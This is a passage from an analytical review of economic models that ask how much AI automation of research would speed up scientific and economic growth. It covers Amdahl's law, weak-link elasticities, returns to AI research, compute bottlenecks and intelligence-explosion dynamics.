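If a field gains a million researchers but no new laboratories, most of the researchers will soon be waiting for lab space. Economists have modeled this problem formally, and their models are the best support for the prediction claim, that the milestone is a poor guide to how much acceleration follows and how soon.

### The part that stays slow

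In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side. The rest takes as long as before, which limits how fast the whole program can run.

The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose people account for a fraction *h* of the time a project takes, and AI does everything else *k* times as fast as before. The project now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*k* of its former time. However large *k* becomes, that can't fall below *h*, so the speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*. If people account for a tenth of the original time, the limit is 10. AI that works ten times as fast makes the project 5.3 times as fast, and AI that works a thousand times as fast makes it 9.9 times as fast. Halving the human part would raise the limit to 20, so by then handing another task to AI helps far more than speeding up the tasks it already does.

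This is known as Amdahl's law. The arithmetic is indisputable, but *h* is hard to know in advance. Time records show how long people spend on their part of a project today, which may be much longer than that part requires. A group leader who spends a month choosing between two experiments might need only an afternoon if AI could run both within a week. Automation can also create human work. If people have to check every result, they will have ten times as much checking to do when AI produces ten times as many results.

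The law also concerns how long one project takes, not how many projects a field can finish. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes at least five years however capable the AI is, but a company with enough money and patients could run fifty such trials at once. Such waits therefore hold a field back most when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

### Weak links

Amdahl's law assumes that doing more of the fast part can't reduce the need for the slow part. In practice it sometimes can, as when a good simulation makes an experiment unnecessary. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for having none of another. Between 0 and 1, more of one input helps somewhat, but every input remains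 essential.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the economy as a set of tasks with σ below 1, which they call weak links. If *p* = (σ − 1)/σ, total output *Y* depends on the output of each task as follows:

*Y*^*p* = *Y*₁^*p* + *Y*₂^*p* + *Y*₃^*p* + …

(The full version also gives each task a weight.) When σ is below 1, *p* is negative, so a task with very large output adds almost nothing to the sum, and the scarcest tasks make up most of it. Even if every task but one had infinite output, the economy would produce only as much as the remaining task allowed.

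Now suppose machines become infinitely productive at some of the tasks, which until then made up a share *s* of all costs. In a competitive market, a group's share of costs equals its share of the sum above. The automated tasks used to contribute *s* of the sum, and with infinite output they contribute nothing. If the other tasks stay as they were, the sum falls to 1 − *s* of its former value. Output is the sum raised to the power 1/*p*, so it rises by a factor of

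(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law with cost shares instead of time shares. As σ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and so does the ceiling.

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. By this formula, infinite productivity in everything software now does would raise GDP by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They then consider all the work a remote worker could do at a computer, and suppose that it earns half of all pay, which is a third of GDP. Automating this work with infinite productivity would raise GDP by 50 percent at σ = 0.5, but by a little less than 20 percent at σ = 0.3. At σ = 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

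### The same formula for research

The table illustrates the formula for a field of research, where *s* is the share of research costs that goes to cognitive work. It shows how many times as much research the field would produce if AI did all of that work with infinite productivity and nothing else changed.

| Cognitive share of research cost | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
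| 90 percent | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99 percent | 7 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

At σ = 0.3, unlimited intelligence would increase research output only about sevenfold, even in a field that is 99 percent cognitive work. For a tenfold gain, AI would have to automate work that accounts for 99.5 percent of research costs. That share falls to 90 percent at σ = 0.5 and to 54 percent at σ = 0.75. The case for a small speed-up therefore depends heavily on σ.

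Most of the evidence about σ comes from the wider economy rather than from research itself. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labor across the economy mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits on σ between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by changing which tasks they automate. They also note that chips hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from around 4.3 percent to 3 percent since 2000. We would expect this if computing has become plentiful while the other inputs it works with have stayed scarce.

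Estimates of σ for research itself vary much more widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 0.61 for σ between research tasks, with a range of 0 to 0.83. If AI automated tasks that make up half of research costs, the gain could be anywhere from zero to thirtyfold across that range. The 0.61 estimate comes from Epoch AI's model of automation, and such models draw on the same economy-wide estimates for capital and labor.

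Some of the best evidence for weak links in research comes from the history of scientific instruments. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Another economist, Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, says that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, while his computer needs a minute. Economics hasn't advanced nearly that fast. He also cites his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how much research teams depend on their weaker members in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The median estimate was about σ = 0.5. But that study compared different people, and people may be easier or harder to replace with one another than with machines.

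### Spending the savings

The figures in the table are for a laboratory that does nothing with the money it saves. But if AI makes half of the work nearly free, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other half. Benjamin Jones's model allows for this. In it, a research team takes prices as given and divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress.

When machines become infinitely productive at part of the work, this adjustment raises the exponent in the formula by one, from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.3, automating half of research costs then multiplies output by 2.7 instead of 1.35, and a tenfold gain requires automating 80 percent of costs instead of 99.5 percent. The same adjustment applies to GDP. If everyone who did cognitive work moved to the remaining tasks and was just as productive there, automating a third of GDP would raise output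 by nearly 80 percent instead of less than 20.

Whether this is realistic depends on what the money has to buy. One laboratory can hire more technicians at the going wage, but if every laboratory tried to hire ten times as many, wages would rise long before they succeeded. No budget can produce ten times as many patients with a rare cancer. Benjamin Jones defends assuming fixed prices because research and development is only about 3 percent of the economy. That is a good reason to ignore its effect on wages in general, but a weaker reason to assume fixed prices for specialists and patients whom only researchers recruit.

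In his main example, σ is 0.5, and machines do half of all research tasks and account for a third of research costs. If those machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. But many of them are telescopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators, which more intelligence would not necessarily improve. If AI could improve only half of the machine tasks, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

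Taking over human tasks makes much more difference. If infinitely productive machines also took over a quarter of what people now do, research could go at most 4 times as fast. If they took over 90 percent, it could go 225 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do at least about half of the human tasks, and at half it would need infinite productivity. If AI did 80 percent of them, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now. So in this model, nearly complete automation could speed research up enormously, as long as the money AI saves can buy more of everything else.

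Even then, the economy might not grow ten times as fast. Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck", in which some tasks hold back each field and the slowest fields hold back the economy. For example, much better solar cells do little for someone whose main problem is dementia. He also argues that a modest acceleration would matter. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as rich as people are today.

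### Four stages of discovery

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages instead of tasks: finding a question, having an idea that might answer it, designing something to try, and testing the design. In their model, scientific productivity is the team's ability at each stage, multiplied together.

Doubling any one of the four numbers doubles their product, but three of them can grow only so far. They are the probabilities of finding a question, having a usable idea and choosing a working design, and no probability can exceed 1. Suppose one in a hundred of the molecules a team tests binds to its target. A perfect design tool would make the team a hundred times as productive, but better design could add nothing after that. The pace would then depend on how many tests each scientist could run, which has no such mathematical limit but requires robots,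 materials and, in medicine, patients.

Materials science shows why testing matters. An AI system called GNoME predicted about 380,000 stable crystal structures, but somebody still has to make a crystal to find out what it does. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million simulations to look for materials that could capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics said the candidates had trouble binding to carbon dioxide at all. One of the researchers replied that the team was trying out methods, not trying to identify new materials conclusively. Agrawal and colleagues also cite a study of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. It found that after AlphaFold arrived, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its predictions.

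All of this makes testing a plausible bottleneck. The case for a permanent human bottleneck is weaker, because Agrawal and colleagues assume it. In their account, people will remain necessary for about the next ten years for judgment, such as guessing at an explanation from very little data. Their example of what AI finds hard is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from two or three cases. But they also report that scores on these puzzles rose quickly. The top models scored about 9 percent in early 2024, and a specialized system reached 87.5 percent by the end of that year. On a harder set introduced in 2025, the best systems reached 54 percent by January 2026, close to the 60 percent that individual people score. Agrawal and colleagues still expect a gap to persist across the wide range of tasks that require judgment. They may be right, but we can't use their model to predict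 what would happen if the gap closed.

### From faster research to faster growth

Unlike a one-off rise in GDP, a one-off rise in research output has effects that grow over time, because people go on using old ideas as new ones arrive. If AI doubled a car factory's output, the factory would make the same number of extra cars each year. But suppose AI doubled research output, and research then raised productivity by 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent. After twenty years, productivity would be about 22 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and the gap would still be growing.

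But the faster growth might not last. Benjamin Jones cites evidence that research has to keep increasing just to sustain the same percentage rate of progress, both in the economy and in computer chips. If so, a single jump in research output speeds progress up at first, but growth then drifts back toward its old rate. Technology stays permanently ahead of where it would have been, but its lead levels off.

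Acceleration lasts only if new ideas lead to more automation, which in turn leads to more new ideas. Jones and Tonetti also model this feedback, assuming that society spends a fixed share of its output on research. The resulting ideas improve machines, which take over each task once they can do it more cheaply than people. People also get better at their tasks, but only by 0.5 percent a year.

Jones and Tonetti calibrate the model in two ways. In the cautious version, AI continues the historical trend, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the difference they estimate for US private business since 1950. In the fast version, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where they estimate a difference of 9.5 points.

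Growth in the very long run depends on whether the economy ever stops needing people. If even a few percent of tasks always require them, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, 0.5 percent a year. If machines can at some point do everything, growth explodes, meaning it keeps accelerating until the equations give an infinite income on a particular date. If the share of tasks that people do shrinks forever without reaching zero, growth may or may not explode.

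In the cautious version, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. All three long-run cases look the same for about 75 years, so economic data from those years could not show which one applied. In the fast version, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But growth in that version starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual rate, so the result is better read as an estimate that an explosion takes about forty years than as a forecast for 2060.

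These figures come from the March 2026 draft and, according to that draft, may change. In January, Jones and Tonetti had put the gain in income by 2060 at 19 percent. In slides for a May talk, Charles Jones showed growth in the fast version reaching 13 percent a year, up from just under 10 percent in the March draft.

The long-run results are also sensitive to assumptions that are hard to check. In the intermediate case, growth explodes if a measure of the strength of the feedback is above 1, and otherwise settles at a steady rate. The measure is 0.95 in the cautious version and 2.06 in the fast one. If we change only σ, from 0.3 to 0.5, in Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for this measure, its value in the cautious version rises to about 1.3, so growth would eventually explode there too. If we instead halve the rate at which machines take over tasks, its value falls to about 0.6, and growth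 would settle at little more than 1 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimated that rate of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks people had automated by which year, and they call this measurement "heroic".

The model also can't represent AI that automates science but little else. In the model, ideas are made from final goods, so research uses some of everything the economy produces and has the same weak links as the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, including running a kindergarten classroom, playing professional sports and caring for a patient with dementia at night. Few experiments depend on these tasks, but in the model they hold back research as much as they hold back everything else. Forecasting what happens when AI takes over research before nursing requires a model that separates the two, such as the network model by Tom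 Davidson and co-authors.

### Objections to the slow forecast

In March 2026, Dominic Coey replied to the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He considers the model a reasonable way to measure how much past growth came from automation. But he doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects rapid growth from AI, because a growth economist would have recognized all its parts ten years ago.

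He objects, for example, that inventors can choose what to work on, whereas the model assumes each new idea improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. When one task holds up everything else, whoever fixes it can make a fortune, so we should expect people to put unusual effort into the tasks that matter most. This is a good point about tasks that better technology can speed up, but it helps less with physical waits, such as waiting to see whether a slow-growing tumor comes back, because no reward can shorten them.

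Coey also objects that the model has only one kind of idea, so it can't represent AI research that leads to better AI research. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas become harder to find at a rate estimated from the past, but Coey doubts that the research process will stay the same. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, or choose better experiments, though he admits that the evidence for this is still anecdotal.

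He also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment in AI instead of with the human population. This would make less difference than it seems, because the model already lets machines replace people completely at any task they do cheaply enough, and a digital worker is in effect another such machine. If digital workers could do *every* task, growth would explode as it does under full automation. Otherwise, output would still depend on the people who did the rest.

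Coey's most interesting objection is to the model's assumption that a computer either does a task or plays no part in it, and so never makes a person better at it. Coey suggests that people and AI will often do a task together, so that better AI also makes people more productive at the bottleneck tasks. Human productivity might then grow much faster than 0.5 percent a year, and a permanent role for people would no longer mean slow growth. Jones and Tonetti could answer that a shared task is really two tasks, one for the machine and one for the person, but they would then have to show that people's productivity at their part would still grow slowly.

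Coey does not build an alternative, and concedes that it takes a model to beat a model. The blogger Bayesian Investor keeps the model but disputes its inputs. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because robots will be able to do general labor about as well as a typical person by around 2030. The post argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor, which is half right. Growth in the model is slow because people do the scarcest tasks and improve slowly, so replacing them with fast-improving machines would remove that constraint. But Bayesian Investor expects other weak links, such as energy, to limit growth after 2030. How much an energy shortage would reduce output still depends on how easily other things can replace energy, which is what σ measures.

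### Ninety-nine percent and a hundred

If people always kept 5 percent of tasks and machines became infinitely good at the other 95 percent, output in Jones and Tonetti's model would rise to about 3.6 times its former level. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve. If people kept no tasks, there would be no such ceiling. The phrase "essentially all" could cover either case, so its vagueness matters a great deal for predicting acceleration.

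A human role can be small enough not to matter. Suppose people's only role in research was to sign approvals, and this accounted for a ten-thousandth of the cost. According to the formula for weak links, research output could still rise about 50-fold at σ = 0.3 and 10,000-fold at σ = 0.5. These ceilings assume infinitely productive machines, so actual research might never reach them. But if each signature took a committee six months, the delay would limit the speedup under Amdahl's law, however little the committee cost.

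Full automation doesn't guarantee a large speedup either. In Benjamin Jones's main example, if machines took over every research task but were no more productive, on average, than the machines laboratories already use, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. A much larger speedup would require better or cheaper machines. Research would also still have to wait for physical processes, which these models leave out because they treat research entirely as work that people or machines do.

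## Whether full automation of research work would bring acceleration

Even if AI took over every human activity in research, research might not keep getting faster. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, concedes that he has not shown that it would. He grants that if AI could do only 99 percent of what research needs, the other 1 percent might hold progress back so much that growth fell far short of his forecast. He also grants that AIs able to do everything might still have to wait for real-world experiments, which "could slow them down a lot". He has not spelled out how each activity, including waiting for an experiment to finish, could go quickly.

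Karnofsky replies that such extreme automation need not cover all of science or the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop ever better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that build more computers where energy and metal are plentiful. Each would help produce the others, so energy, materials and computing power could grow explosively. Developing these technologies avoids some of the slowest parts of research, since testing a solar cell doesn't require patients or ethics approval. But it involves mines, factories and rockets, so AI would have to take over much of industry as well as research. Karnofsky expects closer study to support his view, partly because the people he has talked to seemed well informed. He admits that this is less reliable than a detailed account of which activities AI could automate.

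The statistician I. J. Good was more confident. In 1965 he argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that it might not. The argument needs four premises:

- People can run very many copies of an AI researcher.
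- The copies' work produces more and better AI.
- These gains outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
- Computers, equipment and physical waits do not cap the result.

If all four hold, the pace of research keeps rising even if nobody adds people or chips. A one-off jump in pace requires much less.

### Millions of copies

Once a company has trained an AI that can do a researcher's work, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many that would be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers.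 Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ.

In the 2025 revision of their 2023 paper *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek start instead from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ computations per second. They calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world now. Chan and colleagues' central estimate for a single company is twice that, so these figures are very rough.

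Both calculations also assume that running the AI takes little compute. If the first AI able to do all research needed a thousand times as many tokens as today's models, the number of AI researchers would fall from 20 million to 20,000. That would still be a large research staff, and it would grow as chip capacity increased. Trammell and Korinek note that the capacity of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years.

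A large number of researchers might not make up for low quality. Karthik Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that in standard growth models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, which is a good objection to forecasts that count copies of today's AI. The objection is weaker if AI can do everything the best human researchers do, because every copy would then be as capable as Radford. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the average ability of human researchers has fallen as a larger share of the population has gone into research. A company that copies its best model avoids this decline, though the copies may still duplicate one another's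 work.

### Research that makes more researchers

The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its chips and on how efficiently its software uses them. If these AI researchers find a way to run the same AI with half the computation, the company can run twice as many of them on the same chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that models of this process describe an explosion of labor more than of intelligence. He treats the models as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. It is harder to say how much that would add. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to gains in capability, but they call this potentially questionable.

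Better AI software and computer chips make it possible to run more AI researchers, who can then improve the software and chips further. Most of science has no such loop. A better cancer drug doesn't create more cancer researchers, human or AI. Medical research can benefit from a growing supply of AI researchers, but it adds to that supply only indirectly, for example by making the economy richer. So the case for self-sustaining acceleration applies mainly to AI research, and other sciences would accelerate only if the gains spread to them.

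The gains from automating AI research might not spread far to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish broad capabilities from narrow ones, and consider that AI might keep improving at optimizing AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work. AI research would then accelerate, but chemists would see little difference.

### Diminishing returns

As researchers use up the easy ideas, each further improvement takes more work. AI research accelerates only if the supply of AI researchers grows fast enough to make up for this. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the research effort that goes into improving it. The models that Chan and colleagues discuss then have the form

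rate of improvement in *A* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much a larger research staff speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, effort grows in proportion to *A*, and the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). That growth rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, which means the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, are above 1.

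*r* is the number of times that software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is 1, each doubling of quality takes as long as the last, and if *r* is above 1, each takes less time than the last. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates shortening doubling times with the human population. A larger population found better ways to farm, which fed even more people. The population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but about 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

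Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) estimates *r* from historical data on three subfields of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would be enough for acceleration. But the 90 percent intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values below 1. Estimates for other fields differ even more. The table adds a figure for chess programs that Tadepalli reports, and figures for chips and the whole economy that Trammell and Korinek take from work by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors.

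| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer chips | 5 | |
| Whole economy | 0.33 | |

Chan and colleagues work out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would mean if nothing else held research back. Across the three subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. Better software now doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

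But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the research staff makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Growth models usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If we halve both λ and β, *r* stays the same and progress still accelerates, but a tenfold speed-up takes about 32 months instead of 17. So even with a precise estimate of *r*, we would know whether progress accelerates but not how soon.

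Estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. The data come from years in which companies were also buying far more computing power, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to research may have come from the extra chips. That would make the estimates too high for a period in which the supply of chips barely grows. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill also measure research effort by counting the people who publish papers, and the result depends on which papers count as part of the field. They consider the data behind the whole debate less reliable than most people realize.

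Tadepalli prefers to measure how efficiently AI runs, since this determines how many AI researchers the same chips can support. His central estimate of the returns is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In his model, self-sustaining acceleration requires that these returns be high enough and that AI take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations. If AI already did every task, only the returns would matter, and they were high enough in 56 percent. He warns against reading such shares as probabilities, but full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration in his model.

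Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the current gain, which companies could measure, is about 9 percent per point and rising.

Even if *r* is below 1, replacing thousands of researchers with millions could make progress jump before it slows again. Taken literally, the equation implies that with λ at 0.7, a thousandfold increase in research effort would make progress about 125 times as fast. Chan and colleagues caution that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year. A jump that large would also require plenty of everything else used in research.

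### Can AI labor replace experiments?

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on computers, so a shortage of chips could hold back progress no matter how many researchers there were. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make this objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They think that if research effort were the only input, a self-sustaining acceleration in software would be about as likely as not. But among the software fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each at three to four times a year, which suggests that experiments matter a great deal. They borrow an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and capital is 0.7. If σ were the same between AI labor and computing power, they argue, the acceleration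 would end before software became even ten times as efficient.

Tom Davidson's reply, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), first calculates what the objection implies, using much the same weak-links formula as Jones and Tonetti and giving labor and computing power equal weight. If σ is about 0.7, unlimited AI labor could make software progress only about six times as fast as it is today. Economists' estimates of σ run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, because abundant AI labor could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimize every part of the process. He expects σ to be above 0.83, which would put the ceiling above 30.

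Davidson has several reasons to distrust estimates from manufacturing. They typically come from cases in which the ratio of workers to machines varies by about a factor of two, whereas AI could change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one, and their median answer was six times.

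Davidson also argues that researchers need chips only to run experiments. If better algorithms halve the computation an experiment requires, the same chips can run twice as many. The supply of experiments would then grow along with the number of AI researchers.

A skeptic can answer that the important experiments are large. Ideas that work in small models may fail in big ones, so useful experiments may have to grow with the leading models. Better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for both in the same proportion, so the number of large experiments a company could run would stay the same. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments have to grow in this way, but nobody knows whether they do.

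Davidson thinks this answer wrongly implies that algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is good evidence that researchers can learn a lot from smaller experiments. But their total computing power grew throughout that decade, so the evidence doesn't show how much they could learn if it stopped growing.

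A commenter on Davidson's post challenged the formula by imagining a company with all its present computers but only one employee, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of normal speed. The formula would imply that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make progress only a few times faster than Bob alone, which is absurd, since today's researchers already do far better than that. The ceiling on acceleration therefore depends on how scarce labor is at the start. If computing power has grown much faster than research staff, as the commenter argues, AI companies may now have a lot of computing power that more researchers could put to better use.

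Measurements haven't settled the dispute. Tadepalli reports that estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labor and computing power range from zero, where the two must be used in fixed proportions, to values at which each easily replaces the other. His own model leaves out computing power for experiments.

The answer may affect how far acceleration goes more than whether it starts. Davidson calculates that if σ is between 0.83 and 1, its exact value makes little difference until research labor has grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone could multiply effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, by 100,000 in less than a year. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give about a 60 percent chance of a much less extreme outcome,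 in which the software intelligence explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress at the current pace into one.

AI may be short of training data as well as chips. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can also learn by generating attempts and checking whether they succeed, but in biology that check may take months in a laboratory.

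### Time between generations

Chan and colleagues say that training a leading model can take three months or more, and that they have no direct evidence of how much such waits would limit an explosion. Ord analyses the limit in theory. He thinks researchers have neglected the "generation time", his term for how long one round of improvement takes.

If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. Progress could then become infinite on a particular date, as it does in many mathematical models of an intelligence explosion. If every round takes three months, only four fit into a year, and progress stays finite however much each round achieves.

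Finite progress can still be extremely fast. If AI went through four rounds of improvement in a year and each made it ten times better, it would be 10,000 times better by the end of the year. If each round brought a larger multiple than the last, progress would be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord points out that this case cannot be described by the usual equations, in which any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. He expects faster-than-exponential progress to end once nobody can shorten the rounds. So a fixed wait rules out the most extreme forecasts but still allows a very large acceleration.

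Developers might greatly shorten the waits for experiments and training runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past, and suggests that later ones could take less and less time. A company that needs half the computation to train a model can finish in half the time, as long as it doesn't use the saving to train a larger model. Developers can also keep improving a model they have already trained. These options exist because developers are waiting for computers to finish, and better software does much less to speed up the construction of a chip factory.

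### Loops through the rest of the economy

If a shortage of chips stops the software loop, AI could help design and build more chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates the odds that each of three loops would be enough for acceleration on its own: about 50 percent for AI that improves software, 65 percent for AI that designs better chips, and 80 percent for AI and robots that build more chips. The loops reinforce one another, so the odds rise to about 75 percent for the first two together and 90 percent for all three. These figures leave out regulation and other human bottlenecks, so they apply only if AI can take over all the work. The loop with the best odds is also the most physical one. It doesn't depend on a supply of new ideas, since robots can build more robots, but it does require time, metal and factories.

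A simple model in Trammell and Korinek's review shows how the rest of the economy can help research accelerate. Machines do the research, and better technology raises output. Part of the extra output pays for more machines, which do more research. If a 1 percent increase in capital raises output by α percent, growth explodes when *r* is greater than 1 − α. With α at one third, roughly capital's current share of income, *r* has to exceed two thirds. The estimate of *r* for the whole economy, one third, is too low. But if machines took over so much of production that α rose above two thirds, an *r* of one third would be enough.

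*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a network of research sectors. Progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better chips help software researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. A sector whose own returns are too low for explosive growth can therefore still take part in it if the other sectors help it enough.

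In their simulation, AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. This supports Karnofsky's reply that automating a small set of activities might suffice, but it doesn't show that software research alone would be enough, because the simulation also includes some automation in every other sector. No one should expect infinite output in 2032, either. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes such infinities literally, and treats them as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before that date. In physical industries, that could happen well before then.

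Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite this finding but say that we lack data on which tasks will remain hard to automate and how much those tasks would hold research back.

### Automating research alone

Trammell and Korinek find that AI might not transform economic growth if it takes over all research while people go on doing most other work. In the standard model with *r* at one third, technology improves in the long run at a third of the population growth rate. If machines do the research, that rises to half the population growth rate. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, technology would improve by 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33 percent.

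This result concerns the very long run, and the years before that could look quite different. Information technology equipment accounts for less than 2 percent of US GDP, so society could pay for much more automated research before it ran out of money or of workers to make chips. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect a temporary period of rapid growth. During that period, researchers could also develop machines that do the rest of the economy's work, which might make the acceleration permanent.

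Trammell and Korinek also discuss theories in which research has a maximum speed. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, adding researchers helps less and less as the rate of progress approaches that maximum. Automating research would bring society to the maximum sooner but wouldn't raise it. Better technology might raise it, for example by making experiments faster, but Trammell and Korinek say we can only speculate about how much.

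In some other theories, the limit is profit. A company that invents a better process makes money from it only until someone invents a better one. If inventions came too quickly, none would earn enough to pay for its own development. Fully automated research could then go slowly because nobody wanted to fund more of it. Governments and charities could fund research that isn't profitable, but they couldn't remove a limit on the speed of experiments.

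Erdil and Barnett think automating all research would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth, but they deny that research would be the most valuable use of such AI. They calculate that private and public research and development has accounted for only about a fifth of US labor productivity growth since 1988, or 0.4 of the 1.9 percentage points a year. About half came from investment in more machines, buildings and other capital. Society also spends about 20 times as much on other labor as on research labor, so AI that could do any job would have far more work to do outside research.

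They also doubt that AI will automate research first. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks an official survey lists for medical scientists need abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies of disease. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

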